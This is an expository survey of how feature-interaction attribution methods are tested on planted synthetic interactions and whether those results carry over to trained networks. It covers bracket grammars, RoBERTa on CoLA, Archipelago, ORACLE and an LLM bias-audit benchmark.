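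A third language, reported in the paper's appendix, consists of palindromes with lower-case letters in the first half and upper-case letters in the second, such as abBA. The zero reference again performs badly. Group Ablation and the two Shapley indices score 0.45 to 0.47 with it, but 1.000 with joint samples. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail", which is true of the brackets and palindromes but not of the identity rule, where each has a perfect score with one kind of reference.

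### What perfect accuracy leaves open

A network could classify every string in the bracket data correctly by counting brackets, without learning which ones belong together. A valid string has as many ( as ) and as many [ as ]. Each invalid string is made by changing one bracket in a valid string into a different one, which always makes these counts unequal. Strings such as ([)], which are invalid but have equal counts, therefore can't appear in the training or test data.

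The interaction scores are some evidence that the LSTM learned to do more than count. If a network only counted, then on ([]) with the bracket swap, the first bracket would have a Shapley interaction value of 1 with both its partner and the second bracket. With ties split evenly, the average relative rank would be 0.75. The same tie occurs in every valid string of four brackets, so a counting network could not have scored 1.000. Checking how the LSTM classifies strings such as ([)] would be a simpler test.

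Even networks that solve a bracket task may work differently inside. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket. Attention patterns control how much each position draws on the others, and earlier researchers had found some that resemble a stack, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues found that the patterns in their networks varied widely and usually did not resemble a stack, although accuracy was at least 97 per cent. They also prove that a transformer can solve the task with uniform attention, where every position gets equal weight.

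This matters less for Shapley indices, which depend only on a network's outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every mixture of input and reference have the same Shapley interaction values, however they compute those outputs. Two networks with equal accuracy can still have different values, because accuracy is measured only on the strings in the data.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) shows how much explanations can differ between models with nearly equal accuracy. Among ten models of the same data, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. These rankings were of single features, but there is no reason to expect interactions to be more stable. Hand-built networks like those of Lee and colleagues avoid the problem.

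### A classifier of English sentences

For their comparison with natural language, Jumelet and Zuidema used the pretrained language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. The resulting classifier is good but far from perfect, with a Matthews correlation of 69.7 (0 is chance and 100 is perfect), so the argument from perfect accuracy doesn't apply.

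This model has no planted interactions, so Jumelet and Zuidema used dependency parses from a standard parser as a substitute for the ground truth. A dependency parse attaches every word except one to a parent word. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, the first "the" attaches to "sugar", and "sugar" attaches to "mixed". The score is the average relative rank of each word's parent among all the other words. Jumelet and Zuidema stress that this is only one possible test, since other interactions probably matter to the model too.

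They kept only sentences of up to 14 words, so that they could calculate both Shapley indices exactly, and dropped any with words that the model splits into pieces. This left about 60 per cent of the validation set. They left out Archipelago because it assigns each word to a single set, but several words can share a parent.

The best result was 0.757, for Group Ablation with a padding symbol as the reference. In a 14-word sentence, that score would mean about three words ranked above the parent. With the same reference, Shapley-Taylor scored 0.708, the Shapley interaction index 0.668 and Integrated Hessians 0.516. The zero reference, which had done very badly on brackets, gave the second- and third-best results overall: 0.746 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.741 for Shapley-Taylor.

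If Group Ablation ranked pairs in reverse here too, removing a word together with its parent would usually hurt acceptability less than removing it with another word. This is plausible, because removing "the" and its parent "sugar" from the example leaves "I mixed into the butter", which is better English than "I sugar into the butter", which is left after removing "the" and "mixed".

Scores were lower for longer sentences, with a rank correlation of −0.38 for Group Ablation with the padding symbol. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the larger number of words to choose from, which makes a word's largest interaction less likely to be with its parent. That would explain a fall in the share of parents ranked first, but relative rank already adjusts for length, so chance stays at 0.5. Scores may instead fall because longer sentences contain more distant dependencies, which could be harder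 to recover.

They also compared the ranks with the model's predictions of whether sentences are acceptable. The correlation was 0.14, which explains about 2 per cent of the variation in ranks. They conclude that the structure they extracted is only partly responsible for the model's judgements.

### The order of the scores reverses

Ten combinations of method and reference appear in both the bracket results and the RoBERTa results. Jumelet and Zuidema do not calculate how well the two sets of scores agree, but a Spearman rank correlation can be computed from their tables. The table below adds the ranks and the last column to their results.

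| Method | Reference | Brackets | RoBERTa | Rank, brackets | Rank, RoBERTa | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | Joint samples | 0.952 | 0.658 | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Group Ablation | Joint samples | 0.938 | 0.491 | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| Shapley interaction index | Joint samples | 0.923 | 0.696 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Independent symbols | 0.881 | 0.704 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
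| Shapley interaction index | Independent symbols | 0.876 | 0.714 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Group Ablation | Independent symbols | 0.822 | 0.518 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Group Ablation | Zero | 0.684 | 0.702 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated Hessians | Zero | 0.591 | 0.577 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Zero | 0.583 | 0.741 | 9 | 2 | 49 |
| Shapley interaction index | Zero | 0.555 | 0.746 | 10 | 1 | 81 |

The squared differences add up to 256, so the correlation is

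1 − 6 × 256 / (10 × 99) = −0.55

The combination that did worst on brackets did best on RoBERTa, mainly because of the references. For Group Ablation and both Shapley indices, joint samples are the best reference on brackets, followed by independent symbols and then zeros. On RoBERTa, the order is reversed for all three methods.

Ten cells are too few to make the exact correlation reliable. Even if the cells were independent, a correlation this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in ten. They are not independent, because they combine only four methods with three references and all the scores in each column use the same network. Leaving out the four cells with a zero reference weakens the correlation to −0.31.

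The same calculation for brackets and palindromes gives 0.87. Methods and references that work on one artificial language therefore tend to work on the other, although the two tasks are similar and the LSTMs have the same design. Consistent results on these two tests would have predicted the ranking on RoBERTa poorly.

### Poor transfer or a poor ground truth

Jumelet and Zuidema consider two explanations for their results. The synthetic tests may have failed to predict how the methods perform on a language model. Or the tests may have been predictive, but RoBERTa may use dependency structure less than expected. In that case, even a faithful method would score low, because the interactions it reports would not follow the parse.

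They call the underlying difficulty the "Attribution Generalisation problem": showing that results from small, controlled settings also hold for very large models. They leave it unsolved and warn that it would be premature to conclude from one comparison that small synthetic tasks can't predict behaviour on complex ones.

We can't tell from the study which of the two explanations is right, because nobody knows RoBERTa's true interactions. The Shapley interaction index agrees less well with the parses when it uses joint samples than when it uses zeros (0.696 against 0.746), but the joint-sample version could still better describe what RoBERTa does with ordinary words.

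Each value is correct for its own reference input, so the comparison tests which kind of replacement matches grammar. This is not quite the same as testing whether a method is faithful.

The references also changed between the two experiments, even those with the same name. For brackets, the joint samples came from the network's training strings. For RoBERTa, the replacements came from word counts in 100,000 sentences from Google Books. Putting random words into a sentence usually ruins it, and if the model rejects nearly every mixture, its outputs vary too little to calculate much of an interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are a more neutral value for RoBERTa than for the small networks.

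### The effect of word distance

A score well above 0.5 does not by itself show that a method has found grammar, because parents are often close to their dependent words. "I mixed the sugar into the butter" can serve as an example, since Jumelet and Zuidema use it to illustrate a high score of 0.93. Suppose that a method ignores grammar and gives the highest interaction to the nearest word, with equal ranks for words at equal distances. The parents then have these relative ranks:

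| Word | Parent | Relative rank of parent |
|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1 |
| the | sugar | 0.9 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.5 |
| into | mixed | 0.2 |
| the | butter | 0.9 |
| butter | into | 0.8 |

The average is 0.72, close to most of the better scores on RoBERTa. Group Ablation scores much higher than 0.72 on the example, so it probably responds to more than distance. But one sentence isn't enough to tell how much of the average score over the whole dataset comes from distance alone. The nearest-word rule would be a more useful baseline than random values.

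Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) include this kind of control in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. They studied Shapley-Taylor interactions in two language models, BERT, which fills in masked words, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. They calculated the absolute value of the four-term difference for two words, keeping the rest of the sentence present and replacing absent words with a padding symbol. Distance between the words, and between the pair and the predicted word, was the dominant factor in both models.

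Singhvi and colleagues then compared only pairs with the same distances. Every statistically significant correlation they found between syntactic distance and interaction was negative, so words closer together in the parse interacted more strongly. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. These results support Jumelet and Zuidema's finding that interactions partly follow grammar. They don't show which method or reference is most faithful, because these models have no known interactions either. Singhvi and colleagues published the work as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

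### A larger planted grammar

Jumelet returns to the study in his doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). He now calls it an underlying assumption that a perfect model of a language cannot rely on spurious shortcuts. He also writes that focusing on feature interactions may have been suboptimal, and that methods tied more closely to a model's internal components might have fewer problems with faithfulness. The results of Wen and colleagues are a reason for caution about such methods, since attention patterns can be misleading too.

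The thesis also describes a way to make synthetic tests more realistic. Jumelet derived a grammar with about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences and used it to generate 7.5 million new sentences. Because the grammar generated these sentences, their structure is known without a parser. He suggests testing interaction methods on models trained on such data, and varying the grammar's complexity to see how faithfulness changes as the models become less accurate.

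Language models will only approximate the grammar on data this complex, so such a test would need another way to find out what they learned. Jumelet's probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal values, could recover many of the grammar's categories from the models. Probes can show that a model contains information about the grammar, but not that two words jointly affect a prediction.

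## Whether synthetic success carries over to real trained networks

A high score on planted interactions is useful mainly as a reason to trust the same method on a network whose interactions nobody knows. That step relies on four assumptions:

- The score reflects the explanation method, and not its sampling budget or the particular network in the test.
- The test defines an interaction in a way that suits the new use.
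- Replacing features with reference values affects the real network in the same way as the test model.
- The real network's interactions resemble the planted ones in order, form, strength and number.

The comparison of artificial grammars with RoBERTa tested all four at once, so the reversed ranking does not show which of them failed. Other studies provide evidence on each one.

### Archipelago on planted rules

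Archipelago did badly on brackets but had perfect scores in the synthetic test from the paper that introduced it, *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020). Its ArchDetect component finds interacting pairs, and its ArchAttribute component gives a value to a set of features.

ArchDetect calculates the four-term difference for a pair twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at their reference values. It squares both results and averages them. For 40 features, this takes 1,642 model outputs, while testing all subsets would take about a trillion. Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature, so each feature is in only one set.

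The test used four functions of 40 features, with every feature set to 1 in the input and −1 in the reference. One function consists of products. The other three each contain two AND rules, which output 1 if all their conditions hold and −1 otherwise. In "two ANDs", the first rule requires features 1 to 20 to equal 1, and the second requires features 11 to 30 to equal 1. In "opposite ANDs", the first rule instead requires features 1 to 20 to equal −1. In "mixed AND", the first rule requires features 1 and 2 to equal 1 and feature 3 to equal −1. The table gives the AUC for ranking pairs.

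| Method | Products | Two ANDs | Opposite ANDs | Mixed AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Tsang and colleagues say the other methods fail because they weren't designed for interactions that appear in these contexts. This can't be the whole explanation for the two Shapley indices. An AND of 20 features has a Möbius coefficient of 2 for the full set and zero for every smaller set except the empty one. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair of these features 2/19, or about 0.105. Shapley-Taylor at order two divides the 2 equally among the 190 pairs, so each gets about 0.011. Null pairs get zero, so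 either index would have an AUC of 1 if calculated exactly. The same holds for the other two AND functions if pairs are ranked by absolute value.

The scores near 0.50 therefore probably come from sampling. The four-term difference for a pair is nonzero only if the other 18 features in its AND all have the required values. If a sampler includes each feature with probability one half, that happens once in 262,144 draws on average. Analysis of variance and Neural Interaction Detection have a related problem if they start from random inputs. An AND of 20 features is true for about one such input in a million, so a network would be very unlikely to learn it.

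ArchDetect can also miss interactions in a mixed AND. If a rule requires features 1 and 2 to equal 1 and features 3 and 4 to equal −1, ArchDetect finds the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) but misses the other four, because neither of its two contexts satisfies the remaining conditions for those pairs. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures of more than three features don't occur, since a neutral reference value should not interact with real content.

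They checked this assumption on two real networks, the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet152, by averaging over more contexts. The top pairs changed a good deal when a second context was added, but much less when a third was added. This is only weak support, because the third context makes up just a third of the average. Stability also doesn't show that the pairs are the right ones.

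### The same methods in different tests

The table compares the results with those from earlier tests. The scales differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column. Scores in brackets are for each method's best reference input.

| Method | Products, rank correlation | Products, AUC | Two ANDs, AUC | Brackets, average relative rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 1.0 | – | 0.837 |
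| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| Shapley-Taylor | – | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | 0.94 | 0.52 | – |
| Archipelago | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.554 |

The methods score almost the same on products. Integrated Hessians, which tied for first in the tests in the paper that introduced it, was perfect on products but well behind the Shapley indices on brackets. A product has the same mixed second derivative everywhere, so the path the method takes from the reference to the input doesn't matter. On brackets, that path runs through blends of symbols the network has never seen.

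The ranking of Archipelago and the Shapley interaction index reverses between the ANDs and the brackets, so a reader who saw only one of these tests would choose the wrong method for the other. Besides the sampling problem, the two tests measure different parts of Archipelago. The AUC on the ANDs uses the pair scores before merging. Merging would have put features 1 to 30 into a single set, although the function contains two rules. On the brackets, merging may have left nothing to rank.

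### What human labels measure

For real networks, Tsang and colleagues compared explanations with human labels. This part of their study tests ArchAttribute, which defines the value of a set as

φ(S) = f(S from the input, the rest from the reference) − f(reference)

ArchAttribute measures the total effect of a set of features, including their main effects. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score from 0 to −2 on their own, and together lower it to −3. The four-term difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, which is positive because the second word adds less than the first. ArchAttribute gives −3. Tsang and colleagues prefer this value because readers expect a negative score for two negative words.

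BERT was fine-tuned on movie reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and each method was scored by how well its values for phrases correlated with these ratings. Its values for single words were compared with the coefficients of a simple linear model instead. For ResNet152, the score was an AUC that measured whether the image segments with high values showed the object that the network had named. Each method was scored only on its own highest and lowest 10 per cent of values.

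| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost when the set is removed | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
| Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations | 0.673 | 0.702 | 0.712 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Sampling Contextual Decomposition | 0.709 | 0.742 | – |
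| Sampling Occlusion | 0.768 | 0.794 | – |
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |

The phrase ratings describe total sentiment, so they favour methods that measure total effects. Integrated Gradients scores only single features, yet it beats all three interaction indices on phrases, presumably by adding up the word scores. If BERT just added up word scores, every correct interaction value would be zero, while ArchAttribute could still match the ratings perfectly. The indices' low scores are therefore not evidence that they measure interactions badly, but they do suggest that interaction values shouldn't be used to judge a phrase's sentiment.

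The word scores raise a separate doubt about the calculations. For a single feature, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value. Shapley-Taylor equals the Shapley value at order one and ArchAttribute's φ at higher orders. The Shapley-Taylor score should therefore match either the 0.168 of the Shapley interaction index or the 0.809 of ArchAttribute, but it is 0.754. Sampling or some other implementation detail must have affected at least one of the three scores.

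Even a well-chosen label describes what people see in the input, which may not be what the network used to reach its answer. If the network recognized a boat from the surrounding water, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and score badly against a label that marks the boat.

### What predictive accuracy measures

Tsang and colleagues, in their paper on Neural Interaction Detection, used predictive accuracy to test the interactions they detected in data with no planted ones. On the California house prices, for example, adding two interactions to an additive model closed nearly all of the accuracy gap between it and the full network. This kind of test suits some of the paper's intended users, such as physicists who want to know which factors jointly provide evidence for a new particle.

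Closing the gap is weaker evidence about the network itself. If two features are close substitutes, adding a pair that the network does not use may close the gap. Weak interactions also hardly affect the gap, so on F6 a list without the three pairs that some networks failed to learn would look complete. Comparing the additive model with the network's predictions instead of the actual prices would come closer to testing faithfulness, but would not solve either problem.

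### When features are correlated

Selbæk and Hammer compared explanations with the model's own predictions on 13 real datasets and their nine synthetic designs. They turned each explanation into a predictor by reading each feature's effect from its curve and adding the effects. The score was the share of the variance in the model's predictions on new data that this sum reproduced.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods: partial dependence; accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up small changes within narrow ranges of a feature; SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and LIME, which fits a linear model around each input. SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, so the researchers first averaged their values into curves.

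The methods' ranking on the synthetic data did not carry over to the real data. On the five designs with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence on average, and lower on all five. On the real datasets, it scored 0.096 higher on average, and higher on 12 of the 13.

The result on independent features follows from theory. When features are independent, partial dependence gives the main effects of functional ANOVA. Their sum is the best additive approximation of the model, so no other set of curves can do better. When features are correlated, partial dependence combines values that rarely occur together, and the model has to extrapolate. The table gives the average scores on real data, with and without a fitted coefficient that rescales each curve.

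| Method | As given | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Rescaling reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the size of the curves, not their shape. Selbæk and Hammer left out another dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the result dominated the averages. Including that dataset would have increased SHAP's lead.

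The same weakness appears in synthetic data when the features are correlated. For neural networks, rescaling the partial dependence curves improved their score by 2.4 per cent at a correlation of 0.30, 18 per cent at 0.60 and 59 per cent at 0.85. For random forests, it never improved the score by more than 4.1 per cent. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trees extrapolate less wildly because their predictions stay within the range they learned, but they did not test this directly. A synthetic suite with correlated features and several kinds of model might therefore have predicted the real-data ranking much better than the designs with independent features did.

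Interaction indices can create the same unlikely combinations because they also replace some features while keeping others. But the study is only indirect evidence about them, because its predictors add up single-feature curves and so don't test whether a method describes interactions correctly.

The rescaled SHAP curves reproduce 82 per cent of the variance in such models, so interactions can account for at most about 18 per cent on average. That share is similar to the one in synthetic designs where interactions have a weight of 0.10 or 0.25, and far below that of a planted term such as x₈x₉x₁₀ in F5, which is pure interaction. A method that succeeds on strong planted interactions may still not reliably separate weaker ones from noise.

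Selbæk and Hammer also tested the scores that researchers use when they have no ground truth. They damaged explanations of the real-data models by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked whether each score rated the intact version better. Their own score did so in 96.7 per cent of cases, and faithfulness correlation, an established score, did so in 98.0 per cent. Infidelity, another common score, rated the intact explanation better than the shuffled one in only 34.7 per cent of cases. Two scores that favour explanations concentrated on few features also usually rated the damaged version better.

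### A reference calculated from the network

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a ground truth for interactions from the trained network. For each pair of features, it applies the functional ANOVA formula for independent features to the network's predictions and uses the typical size of the result as the pair's reference strength.

ORACLE presents a method of the same name, which divides each feature's range into bins and fits a table of main effects and pairwise interactions to the network's predictions. The paper compares this method with five Shapley-based estimators on five kinds of data. The synthetic data have five features, each −1 or 1, with planted products. Airfoil contains noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, and kin8nm is a regression dataset with eight features. The image and text features come from ResNet-18 and BERT.

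The table gives the NDCG score for the top five pairs, which is 1 if they are the five strongest pairs in the right order. Higher positions count for more.

| Method | Synthetic | Airfoil | kin8nm | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.992 | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| KernelSHAP-type estimator | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.945 | 0.824 | 0.965 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.998 | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.882 | 0.855 |
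| SVARM-IQ | 0.947 | 0.671 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.887 | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| DeepSHAP-type estimator | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.926 | 0.918 |

The methods are listed in order of their synthetic scores (before rounding, ORACLE is slightly ahead of the KernelSHAP-type estimator). That order carries over fairly well to the two tabular datasets, with rank correlations of 0.77 for Airfoil and 0.89 for kin8nm. It reverses exactly on the image features, with a correlation of −1, and the correlation on the text features is −0.37. These correlations are rough because they are based on only six methods and many of the confidence intervals overlap. On Airfoil, for example, the interval is 0.687 to 1 for ORACLE and 0.591 to 0.999 for the KernelSHAP-type estimator.

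Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features. Airfoil's features are physical quantities, which bins can represent well. For images and text, they reduced representations from ResNet-18 and BERT to eight numbers that each mix many properties, then trained small networks on those numbers. Because the large networks only supplied the inputs, even the image and text columns do not test explanations of a large network.

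The synthetic scores again depend on more than the choice of index. When the function has only planted products and no higher-order terms, the exact Shapley-type indices all rank the pairs by coefficient size. Exact calculation is easy because five features have only 32 subsets. If the networks learned the function accurately, the scores of 0.887 and 0.869 must come from how the estimators were run.

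The scale also makes poor rankings look good. If the reference strengths on Airfoil resemble those that ORACLE found, a random order of the ten pairs would score about 0.74 on average. The Shapley-based estimators scored between 0.67 and 0.80, so they may have done no better than chance against this reference.

The reference is sound only for independent features. Take f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The average prediction at given values of both features is x₁. The main effects are x₁ and 0.6x₂, because x₁ tends to be high when x₂ is high. Subtracting them leaves −0.6x₂, so the printed definition gives the pair a strength of 0.6, although f does not depend on x₂. Centring the result by rows and columns, as ORACLE does with its own tables, would remove this error, but the reference's definition omits that step.

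The Airfoil results suggest that this problem is real. Kim and colleagues list how much each main effect and interaction contributes to ORACLE's approximation of the network. If the parts were uncorrelated, their contributions would add up to the variance the approximation explains, but they add up to more than twice as much. The residual is 26 per cent of the sum of all the listed contributions, but 44 per cent of the actual variance of the network's predictions. It could include higher-order interactions and binning errors, so the table doesn't show how complex the network is.

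The same table is evidence against assuming that interactions are sparse. All ten pairs contribute something, and the largest contribution is only about nine times the smallest. In F5, 37 of the 45 pairs contribute nothing. The correlations between features may have spread the contributions of a few real interactions over several pairs, but a method for real data has to handle that too.

Kim and colleagues call their reference "model-centric". It depends on the network and the distribution of the inputs, and they don't claim that it recovers the process that produced the data. A match with the reference therefore supports a claim about the network's average behaviour, provided the features are independent and users want the functional ANOVA definition.

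### Planting interactions in real answers

Researchers can also plant interactions in real data. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM GerryMandering* to test methods for auditing bias in language models. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional people in India who differ in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. The models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether the person is anxious. The audit tests whether two identities have a joint effect on these ratings beyond the sum of their separate effects.

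Rahul and colleagues show that the criterion many audits use to detect joint effects can report an interaction when the effects simply add. These audits report a joint effect when the ratings for a combination of identities differ more from a reference group than those for either identity alone. Suppose that a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, with no interaction. Muslim women are then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, which is more than 3 or 4, so the audit reports a joint effect.

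Their own method, Addis, fits an additive model to all six attributes and measures how far the average ratings for each pair of identities are from the model's prediction. To test which distances are too large to be due to chance, it keeps the predictions, randomly flips the signs of the model's errors and recalculates the distances, repeating this 2,000 times. The flips cancel any interactions but preserve the main effects. Rahul and colleagues test 738 pairs and set the threshold so that the chance of any false report should be at most 5 per cent.

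The benchmark starts with real ratings from three language models and removes the interactions. Each new rating is the overall average plus the separate effects of the person's six identities, plus that person's remaining error with a random sign. Interactions are then planted by shifting the ratings of everyone who has both identities in a chosen pair by a known amount. This keeps the real main effects, the number of people in each group and the size of the errors, all of which would have to be guessed if the ratings came from an invented formula.

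The table gives results for planted interactions that had the pattern found in the real ratings and a size of one standard deviation of the errors. The last column comes from datasets with no planted interaction.

| Method | Recall | Precision | False reports per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, shuffled identities | 47.9% | 0.06 | 66.1 |
| Usual criterion, flipped errors | 32.4% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
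| Addis | 84.4% | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Shuffling identities removes main effects as well as interactions, so main effects look like interactions by comparison. Flipping the errors fixes this, but the usual criterion then misses two thirds of the planted interactions because it still measures the wrong distance.

The recall of 84 per cent applies only to interactions of about the size and pattern tested. Addis found a single planted interaction of 0.4 standard deviations in 38 or 53 per cent of cases, depending on its direction, and one of 0.8 standard deviations in 90 or 97 per cent. When the interaction affected only one questionnaire item, recall was 53 per cent at one standard deviation. A separate regression for each item found 97 per cent of these interactions, but only about half of the interactions it reported were correct.

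Real ratings are whole numbers, and rounding makes the task harder because it can create interactions between effects that were additive. Suppose the unrounded rating is 2.3 and two identities each add 0.3. The four ratings of 2.3, 2.6, 2.6 and 2.9 become 2, 3, 3 and 3, so their four-term difference is 3 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −1 instead of 0. On rounded ratings, Addis had a recall of 78.1 per cent and a precision of 0.72, even though the planted interactions were twice as large. It made a false report in 20 per cent of the datasets without planted interactions, compared with at least 73 per cent for the published alternatives. The interactions that rounding creates are present in the ratings the model gives, so whether they count as false depends on the purpose of the audit.

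This benchmark is better evidence than F1 to F10 that success on planted interactions carries over to real data. However, Rahul and colleagues changed the ratings after the language models had produced them, so no model learned or computed the planted interactions. The benchmark shows that Addis can find joint effects in a table of ratings, but it does not test methods that explain how a model processes a prompt.

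Tests of such methods on language models also mix planted and unknown interactions. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2025 evaluation of SPEX, a method that scales interaction explanations to large language models, used synthetic triggers and question-answering tasks. Only the synthetic triggers can provide known interactions. On ordinary questions, researchers have to judge explanations by the model's behaviour, as Thies and colleagues did when they added and deleted parts of CLIP's inputs.

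For a few chosen interactions, researchers can measure the right answer directly on the real model. Rahul and colleagues changed only two identity labels in descriptions of the same person, which gives the four ratings needed for a four-term difference. All four prompts are ordinary descriptions, so there is no need to find a neutral reference input.

These direct measurements confirmed the main finding from the real ratings. Addis had reported an average of 22 of the 738 pairs for the 13 open models, and gender identity with sexual orientation was the strongest combination in every model. Changing the labels reproduced this interaction in all 13. It also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12, which Addis could not have found because too few of the fictional people had the relevant combinations. But the direction of the interactions changed with the prompt's wording, so even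 a directly measured sign may hold only for the prompts used.
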